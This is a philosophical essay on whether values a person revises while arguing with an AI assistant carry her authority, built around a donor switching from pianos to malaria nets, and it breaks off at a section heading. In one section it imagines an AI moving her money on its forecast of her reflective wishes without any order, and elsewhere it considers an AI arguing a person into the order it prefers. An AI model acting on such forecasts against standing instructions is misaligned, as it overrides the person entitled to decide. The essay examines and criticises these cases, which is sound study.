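# Whether Values Revised Under AI Argument Carry a Person's Authority

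## What it means for a changed value to carry a person's authority

An AI assistant that acts for someone takes its direction from what that person wants and cares about. But talking with the assistant sometimes changes what the person cares about, so it may receive instructions based on values it helped to change. Do those instructions carry the same authority as instructions based on the person's earlier values? This question falls under both ethics and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values.

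Much alignment work does not explain what it means for a changed value to carry a person's authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a dominant approach in which an AI is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and argues that this leaves unclear what alignment means once those preferences change. Philosophers have debated a human version of the problem for longer, mostly in medical ethics, where families and doctors must decide whether the earlier or later wishes of a patient with dementia should guide her care. Many of the concepts used here come from that literature, though patients with dementia are losing mental capacities, unlike people who change their minds in an argument.

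### Maya's foundation

Maya runs a foundation that buys pianos for music schools. Its rules let her spend the money as she judges best, and an AI handles the purchases for her. One evening the two of them discuss what else the money could do, and the AI points out that she believes three things:

- Letting a nearby child die to save the price of a piano is wrong.
- Buying pianos instead of saving distant children is fine.
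- Distance makes no moral difference.

If the price of a piano would save a distant child, and the two cases differ only in distance, Maya cannot consistently hold all three beliefs. She thinks it over, gives up the belief that buying pianos is fine, and instructs the AI to move the money to malaria nets.

The AI now has years of instructions from when Maya was devoted to putting pianos in schools, and one new order from her now that she thinks this devotion was a mistake. Should it follow the earlier instructions or the new order? And does it matter that without the AI she would probably still be buying pianos?

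"Which Maya" is a figure of speech, since there is only one of her. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, likewise assumes that people with dementia remain the same people, even though their characters can change far more than Maya's. Following Maya's latest order is the obvious approach and has a lot in its favor, because people change their minds and a good assistant adjusts. But it also lets an AI that would rather buy nets get the order it wants by arguing until Maya gives it.

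### Principal, authority, value, revision

Maya is the AI's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses the word in nearly this way and distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. The children who would sleep under the nets and the piano students have a great deal at stake, but neither group gives the AI instructions.

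A person's commitments have authority when others acting on her behalf should follow them because they are hers, whether or not they are correct. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) illustrates this with a hospital case. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but he refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. His doctor should not operate, even if she is sure he would be better off. On Groll's analysis, Bob's refusal excludes the medical benefits from the doctor's deliberation rather than outweighing them, because he is the person entitled to decide.

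Carl needs the same tube as Bob and also refuses it, but he is too confused to make the decision. Whoever decides for him may still go along with his refusal, perhaps because forcing surgery on him would hurt him more than the tube would help. Carl's wish then counts as one part of what is good for him, which other parts can outweigh, whereas Bob's wish counts as a demand. Groll also contrasts demands with expert opinions. It makes no sense to say "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it", but it does make sense to say that meeting a demand will do no good and that the demand is still a reason to act.

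If Maya's orders work like Bob's, then the AI does not get to check whether she is right about pianos or nets before buying either. The parallel is limited, though, because Bob's decision mainly concerns his own body, while Maya is spending money meant for other people. Her authority comes from her position at the foundation, and someone could reasonably think that this kind of authority is narrower.

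AI companies also use "authority" in a different sense. OpenAI assigns each instruction to its models an "authority level", which determines whose instruction prevails when the company, a software developer and a user disagree. These levels distinguish Maya from a developer, but not Maya now from Maya a week ago.

A value here is a lasting commitment about what matters. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A person can have a strong urge without judging it worth satisfying, and on reflection she may disown it altogether. When she values something, she judges it good or worthwhile for herself in her circumstances, and she accepts that she could be mistaken. Valuing something is also narrower than thinking it valuable in general. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, regards folk dancing and bird-watching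 as valuable but does not value either.

People disagree about how much reflection a value needs. The ethicist Karin Jongsma, Sergeant's main opponent, distinguishes values that people develop over time from wishes that come and go. Sergeant thinks her standard is too strict and cites a case from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in which a patient cannot name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but volunteers for research because she believes she should help her fellow man. That looks like a value, despite her memory problems. The dispute also matters for Maya. Her concern for distant children is a few hours old when she gives the order, and nobody, including Maya, can yet be sure that it is a commitment rather than one evening's mood.

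Value revision here means an actual change in what a person values, brought about by exchanging arguments with an AI. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, sorts value change into three forms. A new value may replace an old one, as when someone changes her view of animals and stops eating meat. It may be added to the old ones, as when a person who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. Or an existing value may become more precise, as when someone who took honesty to mean saying nothing false comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Sergeant also counts a change in the relative weight of values, which may describe Maya best, since she can still love pianos while now thinking that children's lives come first.

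Ammann adds two conditions for a genuine change in values. The change has to show in how the person reasons and acts, and it has to be one that could have gone differently. If it could not have gone differently, the person may only have been working out a value she already held without knowing it. Complying at gunpoint is not a genuine change either, because the victim's values stay the same.

### Four questions about the order

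With these terms in place, the puzzle about Maya comes apart into four questions.

1. Is her new value correct?
2. Is acting on it good for her?
3. Is it her own?
4. Should an AI acting for her obey it?

Being right about the nets does not seem enough to give Maya's changed value her authority, though people who find the argument about distance convincing tend to think it is. If it were enough, the AI could have moved the money before it ever spoke to her, and few people want an assistant that would do that. Being wrong would not obviously cancel her authority either, since Bob may well be wrong about the tube and his doctor must still leave him alone.

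Whether the change is good for Maya is a separate question. She might lose friends and most of her life's work by leaving the piano world. Franklin-Hall argues that living by a value creates new reasons to keep it: someone who has spent years on philosophy has reasons to continue that he did not have when he first chose it over history. So the order might be morally right but bad for Maya. His paper concerns what he calls prudential authority, which an attitude has when something is good for a person partly because the attitude favours it. He deliberately leaves aside a person's sovereignty over her own life. Anyone who applies his conclusions to AI systems therefore needs a further argument to get from whose values determine Maya's good to whose orders the AI should follow. Askell and colleagues also list a user's autonomy separately from her wellbeing. If a user wants a software bug fixed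 in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may say so but should then attempt the fix the user asked for.

Philosophers disagree most about ownership. Jongsma discounts the later values of dementia patients because the patients did not choose what they forgot. Sergeant replies that hardly anyone chooses values in the required sense. Most come from parents, schooling and chance meetings, and we respect them anyway because the person affirms them and takes them as her own. *Advance Directives*, another paper on dementia care, adapts the philosopher John Christman's view that a value is authentic if the person is not alienated from it. Maya's new value is hers by Sergeant's standard as soon as she affirms it, but by Christman's it depends on whether she is alienated from it, and one evening may be too early to tell.

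Whether a value is a person's own does not by itself settle whether an AI should obey an order based on it. An AI booking Maya a table for dinner should not ask whether her wish for noodles is authentic, since most instructions express no deep value and are binding anyway. A value can also be fully her own and still lead her to give an order she has no right to give, such as one to spend another foundation's money. Whether the value is the person's own starts to matter when an order breaks with what she has long stood for and a lot depends on the order.

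Developers are moving their systems towards such cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, sets the goal that models should understand people's intentions and values, beyond interpreting specific instructions, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text also explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Maya's case these sources conflict, because the AI's memory of her is all about pianos while the latest conversation is all about nets.

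### A change of mind and a forecast of one

Now suppose the conversation never took place. The AI has worked for Maya for years and accurately predicts that she would turn against the pianos if someone showed her the inconsistency, so it moves the money.

In this version Maya has revised nothing. The AI is acting on her idealized preferences, meaning what she would want if her information, reasoning or reflection were improved. She has given no order for nets, and her order for pianos still stands. In a similar case from Groll, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so she is not acting against his will, but she surely fails to respect it. The case shows that the absence of an objection is not permission. It does not quite settle the AI's case, because Ernest would be very upset to find out, while Maya is assumed to come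 to approve. Someone who thinks predicted approval can substitute for an order has to explain why it should do so before she has approved of anything.

Maya may also change her mind in a way that careful reflection would not have led her to. Perhaps she was tired, or the AI argued well and she couldn't think of a reply, and after thinking about it for a month she would have gone back to pianos. In that case she has really revised her values and given a real order, but the order is poor evidence of what she would want on reflection.

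### What the AI contributed

Suppose the AI had only corrected a fact, by telling Maya that a school on her list already had three good pianos. She would have taken the school off the list, but her values would have stayed the same. Ammann gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates. She loses interest when she learns that it is empty, though she still likes chocolate as much as before. Hardly anyone would say that an order based on a corrected fact carries less authority than the order it replaces.

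At the other extreme, the AI might have supplied a new value, for example by persuading Maya that beauty counts for nothing compared with the number of lives saved, when nothing she already believed supported that view. The suspicion that she is carrying out somebody else's programme is strongest in this case.

The AI exposed an inconsistency in Maya's views, and this kind of influence is harder to classify than it seems. All the premises were hers, but logic required only that she give one up and didn't determine which. She could have decided that distance matters after all, or accepted that she had no duty to help the nearby child either. She could also have denied that distance was the only difference between the cases, perhaps because a nearby child has nobody else to turn to while distant children have governments and other donors. If the AI laid out all these options, the choice among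 them was hers. If it mentioned only one, it may have supplied part of her new value while appearing only to make her existing values consistent.

Ammann distrusts the claim that Maya cared about children all along and has merely learned a better way to help them, which would mean she only corrected a factual mistake. One can postulate a deeper, fixed value behind any change, so postulating one does not explain any particular change.

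Influence by the party that will carry out an order cannot be enough, on its own, to cancel the order's authority. Groll remarks that Bob's doctor can respect his refusal and still think that she ought to try to change his mind. If she succeeds, she may operate, and it would be odd to call his consent void because her arguments produced it. An AI's position is somewhat different. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with a very large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They permit it to offer evidence and well-reasoned arguments, and forbid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. These rules cover only how an AI argues, so an AI that followed them all with Maya would still need to know how much authority her order has afterwards.

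### The main views

On some views, informed reflection reveals what a person really wants, so Maya's order for nets deserves obedience to the extent that she would still give it after reflecting well. Others say that what counts is her current commitments, because they are her latest judgment about what matters, whether or not better reflection would change them. Critics of idealization object that a value can survive every improvement in someone's reasoning and still be alien to her. Maya, for example, might find no fault with the argument for nets and still be unable to care about its conclusion. Others, including Ammann with her idea of legitimate value change, look at how the change happened, and for them the order's standing depends on whether the conversation respected Maya's own part in it. Some would also ask whether Maya could have stopped the conversation, steered it or taken the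 question to someone else, or whether the AI that was going to carry out the order had also decided which arguments she would hear.

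## The view that informed reflection shows what a person really wants

Maya ordered pianos before she noticed that her beliefs about nearby and distant children conflict, and she ordered nets afterward. If informed reflection shows what a person really wants, the order for nets has more authority, because when she made it she knew everything she had known before, had also faced an argument she had missed earlier, and was still trying to spend the foundation's money well.

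### Orders that rest on mistakes

People often want things because they have their facts wrong. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated how many of the world's children get vaccinated and overestimated extreme poverty. Someone with those beliefs might drop some of her preferences about foreign aid after seeing the figures. Kazeev and Phan conclude that AI should serve people's aspirations rather than their raw preferences. But they are concerned with whole populations, and they propose fixed standards such as accuracy and honesty rather than closer study of what one person wants.

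Missing information can mislead as badly as false information. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the philosopher Robert Noggle describes Dave, an unhappy loner whose life would be much richer with a cat. Dave has no false beliefs about cats, but it has never occurred to him to get one. Noggle argues that if failing to want something because of a false belief is a mistake, then so is Dave's failure to want a cat.

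The argument so far has been about what would be good for people, which is separate from authority, but it bears on authority because an order is usually an attempt to achieve something. Maya told the AI to buy pianos because she thought it was a good use of the money. If the AI kept buying them after she changed her mind about that, it would no longer be serving the purpose of her order. An AI that buys nets isn't overruling Maya, because she told it to buy them, whereas a doctor who operated on Bob because a better-informed Bob would agree would be ignoring his refusal. The view is most persuasive in cases like Maya's, where the person actually gave the more reflective order.

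### Full-information accounts

The idea began as an account of a person's good. In his nineteenth-century *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's proposal that a person's good is whatever he desires. Sidgwick rejects this because a man can crave champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the illness but doesn't feel it in advance, so it hardly weakens his craving. Other pleasures turn out worse than expected. Sidgwick therefore takes the desirable to be what someone would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. On this view, a person's good on the whole is what he would now seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, all the consequences of every action open to him.

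The word "now" matters because, as Sidgwick points out, some conduct changes what people desire, so that they prefer a lesser good and live contentedly with it until they die. Checking whether the person later regrets his choice would be simpler, but it would miss these cases. Maya's satisfaction with the nets a year later would prove little, since the conversation that changed her values could also have produced the satisfaction. Sidgwick's test is whether Maya, as she was before the conversation, would have chosen the nets if she had vividly imagined both futures.

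He was not entirely happy with his own definition, because it refers only to facts, including facts about what someone would desire, and contains no judgment of value. He accepted it as intelligible, but thought it closer to common sense to say that a calm desire for one's own good carries a dictate of reason.

Richard Brandt, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, turned the forecast into a procedure. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" confronts a person's desires with relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. Brandt excludes the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods, because each could introduce values from outside.

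Maya's evening with the AI does not meet this standard. The three beliefs the AI listed are all about what is wrong, fine or morally different, so the argument consisted almost entirely of evaluative language. Nobody has tried to persuade her with only the facts about what malaria does to a child, how many nets a piano would buy, and what the music school would do without the piano. Brandt would want to know whether those facts alone could change her mind.

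Sennett objects that Brandt is too lenient towards desires that no information can change. A compulsive eater who fully understands the danger and still craves food has a rational desire on Brandt's definition. Brandt knew that desires learned very early might count as rational for this reason, and he accepted it. If Maya has loved pianos since she was six and no fact about malaria changes that, her love of pianos is rational too. That may well be the right result, but the definition doesn't rank her concern for distant children above her love of pianos.

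Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), replaces the procedure with an imaginary adviser. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

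### Why the ideal self only gives advice

It would be simpler to ask what A+ wants for himself. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, shows where that goes wrong. With Maya as the example, her explanation runs like this:

1. Suppose Maya has a reason to do something exactly when she would be motivated to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational.
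2. Maya knows very little about malaria, so she has a reason to read about it.
3. A fully informed Maya already knows everything about malaria, and has no motivation to read about it.
4. It follows from the definition that Maya has no reason to read about malaria, which is absurd.

Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy. The definition relies on a conditional, "if Maya were fully informed", and making the condition true removes the ignorance that gave her the reason. Robertson discusses another example, from the philosopher David Sobel, about a food so peculiar that anyone who has tried it is glad to have done so but never wants it again. An ideal self who knows the taste has no wish to eat the food, but would still recommend it to someone who has never had it. Treating the ideal self as an adviser avoids the error, because she can recommend things she doesn't want herself.

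The change makes a practical difference. Maya-Plus might care about nothing except saving lives. But she knows that the actual Maya has spent most of her working life on pianos, is good at it, and might lose heart if she gave it all up in one evening, so she might advise Maya to move half the money. Even if Maya-Plus would place the order for nets herself, she might not advise Maya to do the same.

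Railton's version still has trouble with some cases. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, considers a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider. His ideal self shares this desire but is far more intelligent, so he would see being in the man's position as a terrible decline and would want to die, even though the actual man has not declined. One repair is to tie the desire to the man's actual level of intelligence before idealizing him.

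Railton admits that supplying all this information may disturb the desires he wants to measure. He adds that this happens on a small scale with ordinary people, whose preferences tend to shift when someone merely asks them to reflect. Maya's AI would face this problem constantly, because a conversation meant to find out what she would want on reflection could instead create that want.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

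Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, brought a similar idea into the field with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what a superintelligent AI should be trying to do. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is for box B because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked without really helping him.

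In this case the step from decision to volition is so short that people hardly notice it, and simply say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's full definition goes much further. It describes what humanity would wish for under a series of conditions:

- **"Knew more".** This is the diamond case, in which a simple fact changes Fred's choice.
- **"Thought faster".** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would find a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking better as well as thinking longer.
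- **"Were more the people we wished we were".** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.
- **"Had grown up farther together".** People develop by dealing with one another, so the AI should not model each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.
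- **"Converges rather than diverges".** Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for them to decide.
- **"Cohere rather than interfere".** The AI should act where people's wishes agree. It should also consider how strong and clear the wishes are, so a firm minority can block a confused majority.
- **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".** A desire counts only if the person would want it to count.
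- **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted".** The procedure may rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

The conditions of growing up together and coherence matter mainly when an AI acts for everyone at once. For Maya alone, the most helpful condition is being more the person she wishes she were. If she has always wanted to be someone whose concern for a child doesn't fade with distance, then she has a reason to choose the nets even while the pianos still attract her more, and that reason rests on her own standard rather than the AI's.

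Yudkowsky also considers an extrapolation's distance from the person's present self. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. As the distance grows, a positive recommendation should lose force faster than a warning. If an AI predicts that Maya would bitterly regret an irreversible transfer, it therefore has a better case for delaying the transfer than for funding a project whose appeal it cannot explain to her.

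Yudkowsky sets a strict limit between friends. A helpful person should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to immensely powerful AI systems, because he thinks a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway has not helped anyone. That raises the question of who should run such an extrapolation and with what safeguards. But Maya's case meets even the stricter standard for friends. If she had heard the argument and still wanted pianos, a friend would have had to buy them, but she agreed with the argument and ordered nets.

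### From an imaginary self to an actual conversation

Sidgwick's forecaster, Lonnie-Plus and the extrapolated Fred are hypothetical, whereas Maya is an actual person who has had one conversation and is still far from fully informed. To show that her new value has more authority than her old one, a defender of these accounts has to add that the conversation brought her closer to what she would want with full information.

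Railton argues in a footnote that we often know how a limited change in belief would affect someone's desires, and that a large change can consist of many limited ones. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. If the order of such steps makes no difference in the end, enough of them lead to A+. Railton calls this condition "a big 'if'", and whether reflection leads to one answer is a large question in itself. If he is right, though, Maya's evening can count as one of the steps.

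Even then, more information need not lead to a better choice. Suppose Maya learns how many lives nets can save, but not that the charity she has picked already has two years' worth of undelivered nets in a warehouse. She moves her money from pianos to that charity. She would have stayed with pianos if she had learned nothing, and if she had known everything, she would have done the same until she found a better charity.

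So the defender needs Maya's change of mind to survive what she has yet to learn, and an AI can partly test this. Before it sends the money, it can find and show her the considerations most likely to change her mind back, such as the charity's delivery record or the best case for special duties to people nearby. If she still wants nets, her order is better evidence of what she would want on full reflection. Asking her only to imagine that one of her beliefs is false would be less useful. Kazeev and Phan regard such questions as only a partial improvement on taking preferences at face value, since the answers can still reflect the beliefs people already held.

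It also matters how the conversation changed her mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later presentation of Yudkowsky's idea for individuals, lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. Arguments count only if they aren't "hacking my brain". Arbital compares arguments that do this to a pill that makes someone think murder is right. The pill would change her opinion without making murder right, and her later approval of murder is no reason to consider the pill harmless beforehand.

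If the AI's argument affected Maya the way a pill would, her new enthusiasm for nets is no evidence of what she would conclude on reflection. If it pointed out a conflict that she could check for herself, her response is some evidence. Arbital separates valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds" using conditions that the person herself would endorse. Maya could at least apply that test. Either way, her revised value has authority only as evidence of what she would conclude on reflection. If a month of careful thought would return her to pianos, then on this view her old orders were the better guide to what she really wants.

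### Mistakes about means and choices between values

Idealization looks easy in the diamond and milk examples because nobody doubts that Fred wants a diamond or that Lonnie wants to feel better. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, points out that clear fluids are only a means to Lonnie's health, and that Railton's account has much more difficulty with things that are good for someone in themselves, such as listening to music.

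The eight people below all seem to be making some kind of mistake, and we would naturally say that each would want something different on reflection. The last column shows what reflection has to do to change what they want.

| What the person wants or believes now | What would change it | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing | Learning what it is | Correcting a fact |
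| A woman is passionate about a cause | Learning that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend | Deciding that this origin discredits the passion |
| A woman tries to raise people's average well-being rather than the total | Seeing what her principle implies in strange cases | Choosing between the principle and her intuitions |
| A man is inclined to buy a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives | Imagining those lives vividly | Trusting the vivid view over the detached one |
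| A man trapped by a boulder will die unless he cuts off his hand, and can't bear to | Stepping back and thinking calmly | Trusting calm over horror |
| A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap | Noticing that she is paying to go in circles | Deciding which preference to drop |
| A man thinks he must not let a child drown to save his suit, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no moral difference between the cases | Having to give up one of the three beliefs | Deciding which belief to give up |
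| A woman wants a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't | Siding with the wish | Ranking a desire about her desires above the desire itself |

Only the robot puppy case plainly involves a mistake about the facts or about how to get what one wants. The case of the man under the boulder is arguable, since he presumably wants to live and must lose his hand to do so. In the other cases, information may prompt the change but is not enough to produce it. The traveller can know everything about all three cities and still have to decide which preference to drop.

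Maya resembles the man with the piano, and resembles the man with the suit even more. But if the man with the suit had to give up one of his beliefs, he would give up the claim that the cases don't differ morally. Maya kept that claim and gave up the belief that she was permitted to spend the money on something else. Both end up consistent and neither has a fact wrong, so the conflict alone doesn't show that Maya really wanted nets all along.

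Some philosophers doubt that an ideal self should acquire new goals at all. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* raises the problem that if A+ gains only information and skill at choosing means, he should share A's ultimate goals, which leaves it unclear what he contributes beyond working out how to achieve them. A commenter on the post suggests that a flood of information might naturally change a person's ultimate goals, and the post's author reports that Railton said much the same when asked. The author isn't satisfied. Suppose that learning all the facts about snails somehow gave people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. True information would cause the desire, but nothing about snails would support it, and it would look more like a fault in human psychology than a discovery about what people want. Maya's change is different because the lives that nets save obviously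 bear on whether to buy them. A defender of informed reflection needs some such link between what a person learns and what she comes to value.

### Why idealize at all?

Philosophers disagree about what the ideal self should be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several proposals: she should have full information, have completed Brandt's therapy, be vividly aware of everything relevant, reason faultlessly from her existing motives, or be ideally virtuous. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles some of these philosophers to appeal to idealized desires at all.

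Enoch challenges subjectivists, who hold that things are good for people because people desire them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be right. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, someone who believes in values independent of our desires can say that informed people are better at detecting them, but a subjectivist can't. Enoch concludes that subjectivists appeal to improved desires only because people's actual desires give implausible answers, and he considers this ad hoc. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel remarks that many leading defenders of idealization do this.

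Sobel also has a more direct answer. Suppose someone wants to know which flavour of ice cream she likes best. She should clean her palate between samples, taste them all when she is equally hungry, and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate impression of what she is choosing between. They make sense even though a flavour is her favourite only because she likes it best, and a tester could impose them without knowing which one she will prefer. In the same way, Sobel argues, a desire that depends on a false picture of something is not a desire for that thing as it is. A subjectivist therefore has good reason to care whether people want the actual thing or only their mistaken idea of it.

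The reply seems right, though limited. Sobel defends it for theories of what is good for a person and believes it also applies to reasons for action generally. Maya's case needs this wider application because most of the people her order would help are strangers. She has watched children play the foundation's pianos but has never seen a malaria ward, so she used to prefer something she knew well to something she could barely picture. If the AI helped her picture both, Sobel's argument gives her a good reason to trust the new preference more.

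But perhaps the AI only pointed out that three of Maya's beliefs conflict. Then she has no clearer view of a piano or a net than she had that morning, and Sobel's argument gives no reason to prefer her new ranking. Someone who still thinks the nets have the better claim needs another reason. The obvious one is that Maya considered the conflict and made up her mind, but that reason depends on her having decided, and it would hold even if a better-informed Maya would have decided differently.

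## The view that a person's current commitments decide

On the view that current commitments decide, the AI should buy nets because Maya now stands behind buying them. Someone who holds this view can admit that the argument about distance may be bad, and that Maya might go back to pianos within a month. If she does, she can give a new order.

People mostly treat each other's current commitments as decisive. When a friend gives up meat, her hosts cook her something else without first working out whether she would still be a vegetarian after reading everything on the subject. But the view needs an explanation of why the latest commitment should decide, rather than the oldest or the deepest.

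### The Revision Model

The most developed explanation comes from Franklin-Hall's work on dementia. He describes Mr. Amato, who lives contentedly in a care home and walks around the common areas half undressed. Mr. Amato used to think that privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life, and his children wonder whether that earlier view still counts. On Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, a person's current values ordinarily have the highest authority because they are her latest revision of her earlier ones. The exception is a value she can no longer understand. Because she never revised it, it remains her latest view on the matter and counts alongside what she cares about now.

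The ordinary rule that Maya's case depends on is less obvious than it looks. Maya has to regard her new values as better supported than her old ones, or she wouldn't have changed them, but an observer doesn't have to agree. She now rejects her devotion to pianos, though a week ago she would have rejected the nets, so the observer needs a reason to side with the later rejection.

Later values may take priority over earlier ones because they draw on more experience. Franklin-Hall thinks this isn't enough, since it would let bystanders follow a competent adult's earlier values whenever they had reason to believe her judgment had got worse. He argues instead that people make up their minds over time, starting from what they thought before, and that respecting someone's judgment means letting her later conclusions replace her earlier ones. Anyone who weighs Maya's old and new values against each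 other as if she held both ignores the fact that she reconsidered the old ones and gave them up.

Weighing a person's commitments by how long she held them would also give strange results. Suppose a man wanted for decades to be kept alive no matter what, changed his mind last year, and is now permanently unconscious. If duration counted, his doctors should follow the older wish. An AI would make the same mistake if it kept buying pianos because most of Maya's past orders were for pianos.

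A person's current values can differ from what she feels at this minute. Franklin-Hall imagines Jay, who abandoned his family and badly wants his daughter to forgive him. She leaves a voicemail saying that she does, but by then he is so ill that it only annoys him. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had felt better, because a person's values are what she values when calm and collected. If Maya was exhausted when she ordered the nets, the order may not express even her current values, and the AI can find out by asking her again in the morning.

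### From dementia to argument

Franklin-Hall is writing about people's interests rather than their orders, and he sets aside cases of manipulation, so applying the Revision Model to Maya is an inference. Still, his main argument seems to apply to orders too. If respecting Maya's judgment means letting her later conclusions replace her earlier ones, it would be odd to do that when working out her interests but not when following her orders.

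Franklin-Hall counts a change as a real revision if the person is answerable for it, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind and to judge whether she did so well or badly. A patient whose dementia has destroyed her grasp of an old ideal is not answerable for losing it. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The change need not be deliberate, however. Someone who let an old ideal fade while she was busy with other things is still answerable, as long as she remained able to think about it.

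Maya passes this test if she can still explain what she saw in the pianos. Franklin-Hall compares dementia patients with Don, who meant to stay a bachelor and now loves being a husband and father. His old outlook feels alien to him, but he can still see why a life without family duties appealed to him, so he has revised his values. An AI could ask Maya to explain the case for pianos before it sends the money. If she can only repeat what the AI told her about nets, that is a reason to keep talking. She may still be able to understand her old value and not have tried, so her answer doesn't put her in Mr. Amato's position.

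Suppose that a year ago Maya, knowing how persuasive the AI could be, told it to ignore any later order to abandon the pianos. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract. Franklin-Hall (2023) argues in *Binding the Self* that a person can bind herself this way only insofar as her earlier will better expresses the values she still holds when the time comes. So if Maya still cares most about pianos and merely gave in to a clever argument, the AI should hold her to her earlier instruction. If her values have really changed, the instruction no longer binds her. But she may have wanted to protect herself from a real change, and on this account she can't. The AI also has to judge whether her values have really changed, although she gave the instruction partly so that it wouldn't have to.

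### Choosing what to value

On the Revision Model, values are judgments about what is worthwhile, and a person can get them wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, also defends a person's right to decide, but he gives choice a larger role. He argues that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and that they partly create their values by choosing them, often long before they have complete information.

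One of Carlsmith's arguments starts from the rule that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Suppose Maya has full information. Under this rule, she should do whatever a fully informed Maya would do, but she is the fully informed Maya, so she still has to choose. Carlsmith concedes that some theories avoid this circle, for instance by using what she would find herself wanting rather than what she would decide. But if she has to choose even when she knows everything, her choice tonight is not just a substitute for an answer that more information would have supplied.

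Maya already faced a choice of this kind when she found that her three beliefs conflicted and that logic didn't determine which one to drop. Franklin-Hall similarly grants that the reasons for two ways of life may be evenly balanced and that a person may come to identify with one of them anyway.

On this view, people can take advice from hypothetical versions of themselves but don't have to obey them. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with whatever parts of him led to it. If he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is just another fact about him, and he has to decide what to do about it.

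On this view, Maya may adopt the AI's conclusion tonight, and the AI can't refuse her order on the grounds that a month of reflection would take her back to pianos. She may also hear the whole argument, find nothing wrong with it and order another piano. Even if the AI correctly predicts that three more conversations would persuade her to choose nets, it should still buy the piano. Maya might even believe the prediction and decline the conversations. Carlsmith describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. Knowing that the book would convince her doesn't settle whether she ought to be convinced.

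But choosing a value doesn't change the facts. If the charity has a warehouse full of undelivered nets, Maya is mistaken about what her money will do, no matter how firmly she has chosen to save lives. And if her foundation has promised a school a piano, her change of heart doesn't release the foundation from that promise.

Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how choosing a value differs from picking one at random. This gap matters for his theory of value, but it may matter less for authority. If Maya tosses a coin to choose between two equally good charities, the AI should still pay the one she names.

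### Beth and the dean

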